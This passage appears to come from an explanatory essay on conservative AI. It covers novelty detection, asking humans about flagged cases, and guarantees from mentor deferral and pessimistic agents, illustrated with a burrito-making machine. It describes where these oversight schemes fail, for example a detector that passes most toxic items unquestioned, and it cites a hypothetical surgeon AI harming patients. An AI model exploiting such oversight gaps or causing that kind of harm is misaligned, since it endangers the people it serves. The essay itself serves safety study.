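Suppose, for illustration, that the nanomachine burritos have a total natural probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. A machine that must choose them uses 40 bits, so a limit of 10 bits forbids this. Taylor's answer therefore holds as long as the designer keeps the limit low. But the same limit forbids ordinary burritos too, so the machine makes nothing. If the designer keeps raising the limit until the machine produces something, the first burritos it makes will contain nanomachines.

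Critics of conservatism worry about this *paralysis*, in which the machine can't make anything. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* acknowledges that any new method of making burritos can cause it, even without cosmic rays. In Taylor's *Conservative classifiers*, a timestamp is enough, because new data always have later times than the training data, so the system would reject almost everything. Taylor and colleagues note that a machine may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them. If it can't mix the exact shades of paint on the example screwdrivers, it will recognize all its own screwdrivers as different.

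The limit on false rejections covers only burritos from the original source, so it doesn't prevent paralysis. Copying an example more closely isn't always safer. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* remarks that cloning an example exactly would require nanotechnology, so the product closest to the examples might need the least conservative plan.

*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, by Armstrong, predicts that agents that learn what usually happens around them, for example that people eat the sushi they order, will be far too conservative. In one of Armstrong's examples, a superhuman surgeon might hurt patients to keep their pain after surgery at its usual level. Armstrong proposes making the agents conservative first and then relaxing this while keeping most of the protection, but gives no method for choosing what to relax. A commenter on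 Christiano's 2022 article argues that important tasks, such as finding a cure for cancer, typically require success for unusual reasons. If so, paralysis is most likely on the tasks people most want a powerful machine to do.

### Asking a person about rejected instances

Arbital suggests that a machine could flag unusual steps in a plan and let the user check them before it acts. A good burrito that the detector rejects then causes a question instead of waste. But nobody asks about a burrito that the detector accepts. If the person approves a share m of the strange burritos they see, the share of strange burritos that the kitchen serves is

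β + (1 − β)m.

This is never lower than β, the share it would serve if it threw out every rejected burrito. Asking makes the machine more useful but, at a fixed threshold, can only make it less safe. If questions take little effort to answer, the designer can choose a larger α, which makes the detector stricter and can improve safety. Asking still doesn't help much against the unseen toxin, because at α = 5% the detector accepts 95% of toxic burritos without a question, and a person who sees only the scan has no reason to stop the other 5%.

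The number of questions depends on α. If a kitchen makes 1,000 good burritos a day, α = 5% leads to about 50 questions a day, which take about four hours at five minutes each. At α = 1%, there are about 10. If the kitchen switches to a new method and the detector rejects every burrito, there are 1,000 questions, which take about 83 hours.

Checking every step of a plan makes false alarms more likely. If a plan has 20 ordinary steps and the detector flags each with an independent probability of 5%, it flags at least one step in 64% of such plans. The designer could keep this below 5% by setting α to 0.25% per step, but the detector would then need at least 399 calibration examples to flag anything, and it would accept more dangerous steps.

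Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* weighs the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake. Scale costs so that relying on the classifier costs at most 1 on average for training instances, and let each question cost k. To minimize the worst-case expected cost, the system should rely on the classifier for an instance x with probability

min{1, d × p_train(x)/p_test(x)},

where p_train(x) is the probability of x in the training data, p_test(x) is its predicted probability as the next instance, and d is the number that makes the worst case least costly.

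Suppose large burritos made up 1% of the training data but half of the orders the kitchen now expects. With k = 10, the system never asks about ordinary burritos and asks about 99% of the large ones. With k = 200, it never asks, because questions cost more than the worst mistakes they could prevent. In general, the kinds of instance it ever asks about make up at most 1/k of the training data, so k = 20 corresponds to an α of at most 5%. The calculation requires an accurate prediction of future instances. It also assumes that the cost depends only on x, so the system doesn't ask about a toxic burrito with an ordinary scan.

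Other methods ask the user when the examples leave the answer open. Arbital describes a classifier that has seen one type of tank only in bright pictures and the other only in dim ones. Both "type of tank" and "brightness" fit these examples, so the classifier should ask which one the user meant. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized a learner that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". If one of N possible concepts is correct, the learner can act as a unanimous predictor that asks instead of abstaining. It never makes a mistake, and it asks at most N − 1 questions because each answer eliminates at least one concept. Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist only for simple families of concepts, and that the guarantee requires a correct concept on the list. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the unseen toxin, for which no concept about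 scans is correct.

*Reliable prediction* warns that a learner that queries the most ambiguous cases may choose strange ones that teach it little. Drawing queries from a realistic model of likely cases reduces this problem, but such a model would seldom produce the novel designs that a search might find.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The paper proves that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor never causes one.

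The proof divides the inputs into many sections, and which of two actions is safe may differ from section to section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. With the simplest choice of constants, each wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all million rounds is therefore about 1 in 77,000.

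They also prove that asking the mentor for help works under two extra assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a family that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent learns from the mentor's answers and asks whenever an input is too far from those it has already asked about, so its distance measure acts as a kind of novelty detector. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

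This can take an extremely long time when there are many measurements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed limit on the extra risk over T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of measurements. Halving the limit takes 32 times as many rounds with 2 measurements and about 2 million times as many with 10. The guarantee also covers only the risk beyond the mentor's. If the mentor sees the same scans as the machine, both will serve the toxic burritos, and the extra risk is zero.

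*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) comes closer to the original hope of not having to list every danger. Its idealized agent keeps a set of world models that together hold most of its probability, and chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes defers to a mentor, especially when the mentor seems likely to do better. If the true world is among the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers need not have thought of the event, but it must belong to a class of limited complexity that they choose in advance.

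This theorem could cover the unseen toxin if the agent eventually observes who falls ill and nobody has fallen ill in that way before. It would not cover a second case, which would no longer be unprecedented. The agent also can't be built exactly as described because its calculation is intractable in general, though Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve its caution. They also warn against relying on a mentor to step in. People may avoid a disaster only because the steps that lead to it are too complicated to take by accident, and they may not recognize those steps when a machine takes them.
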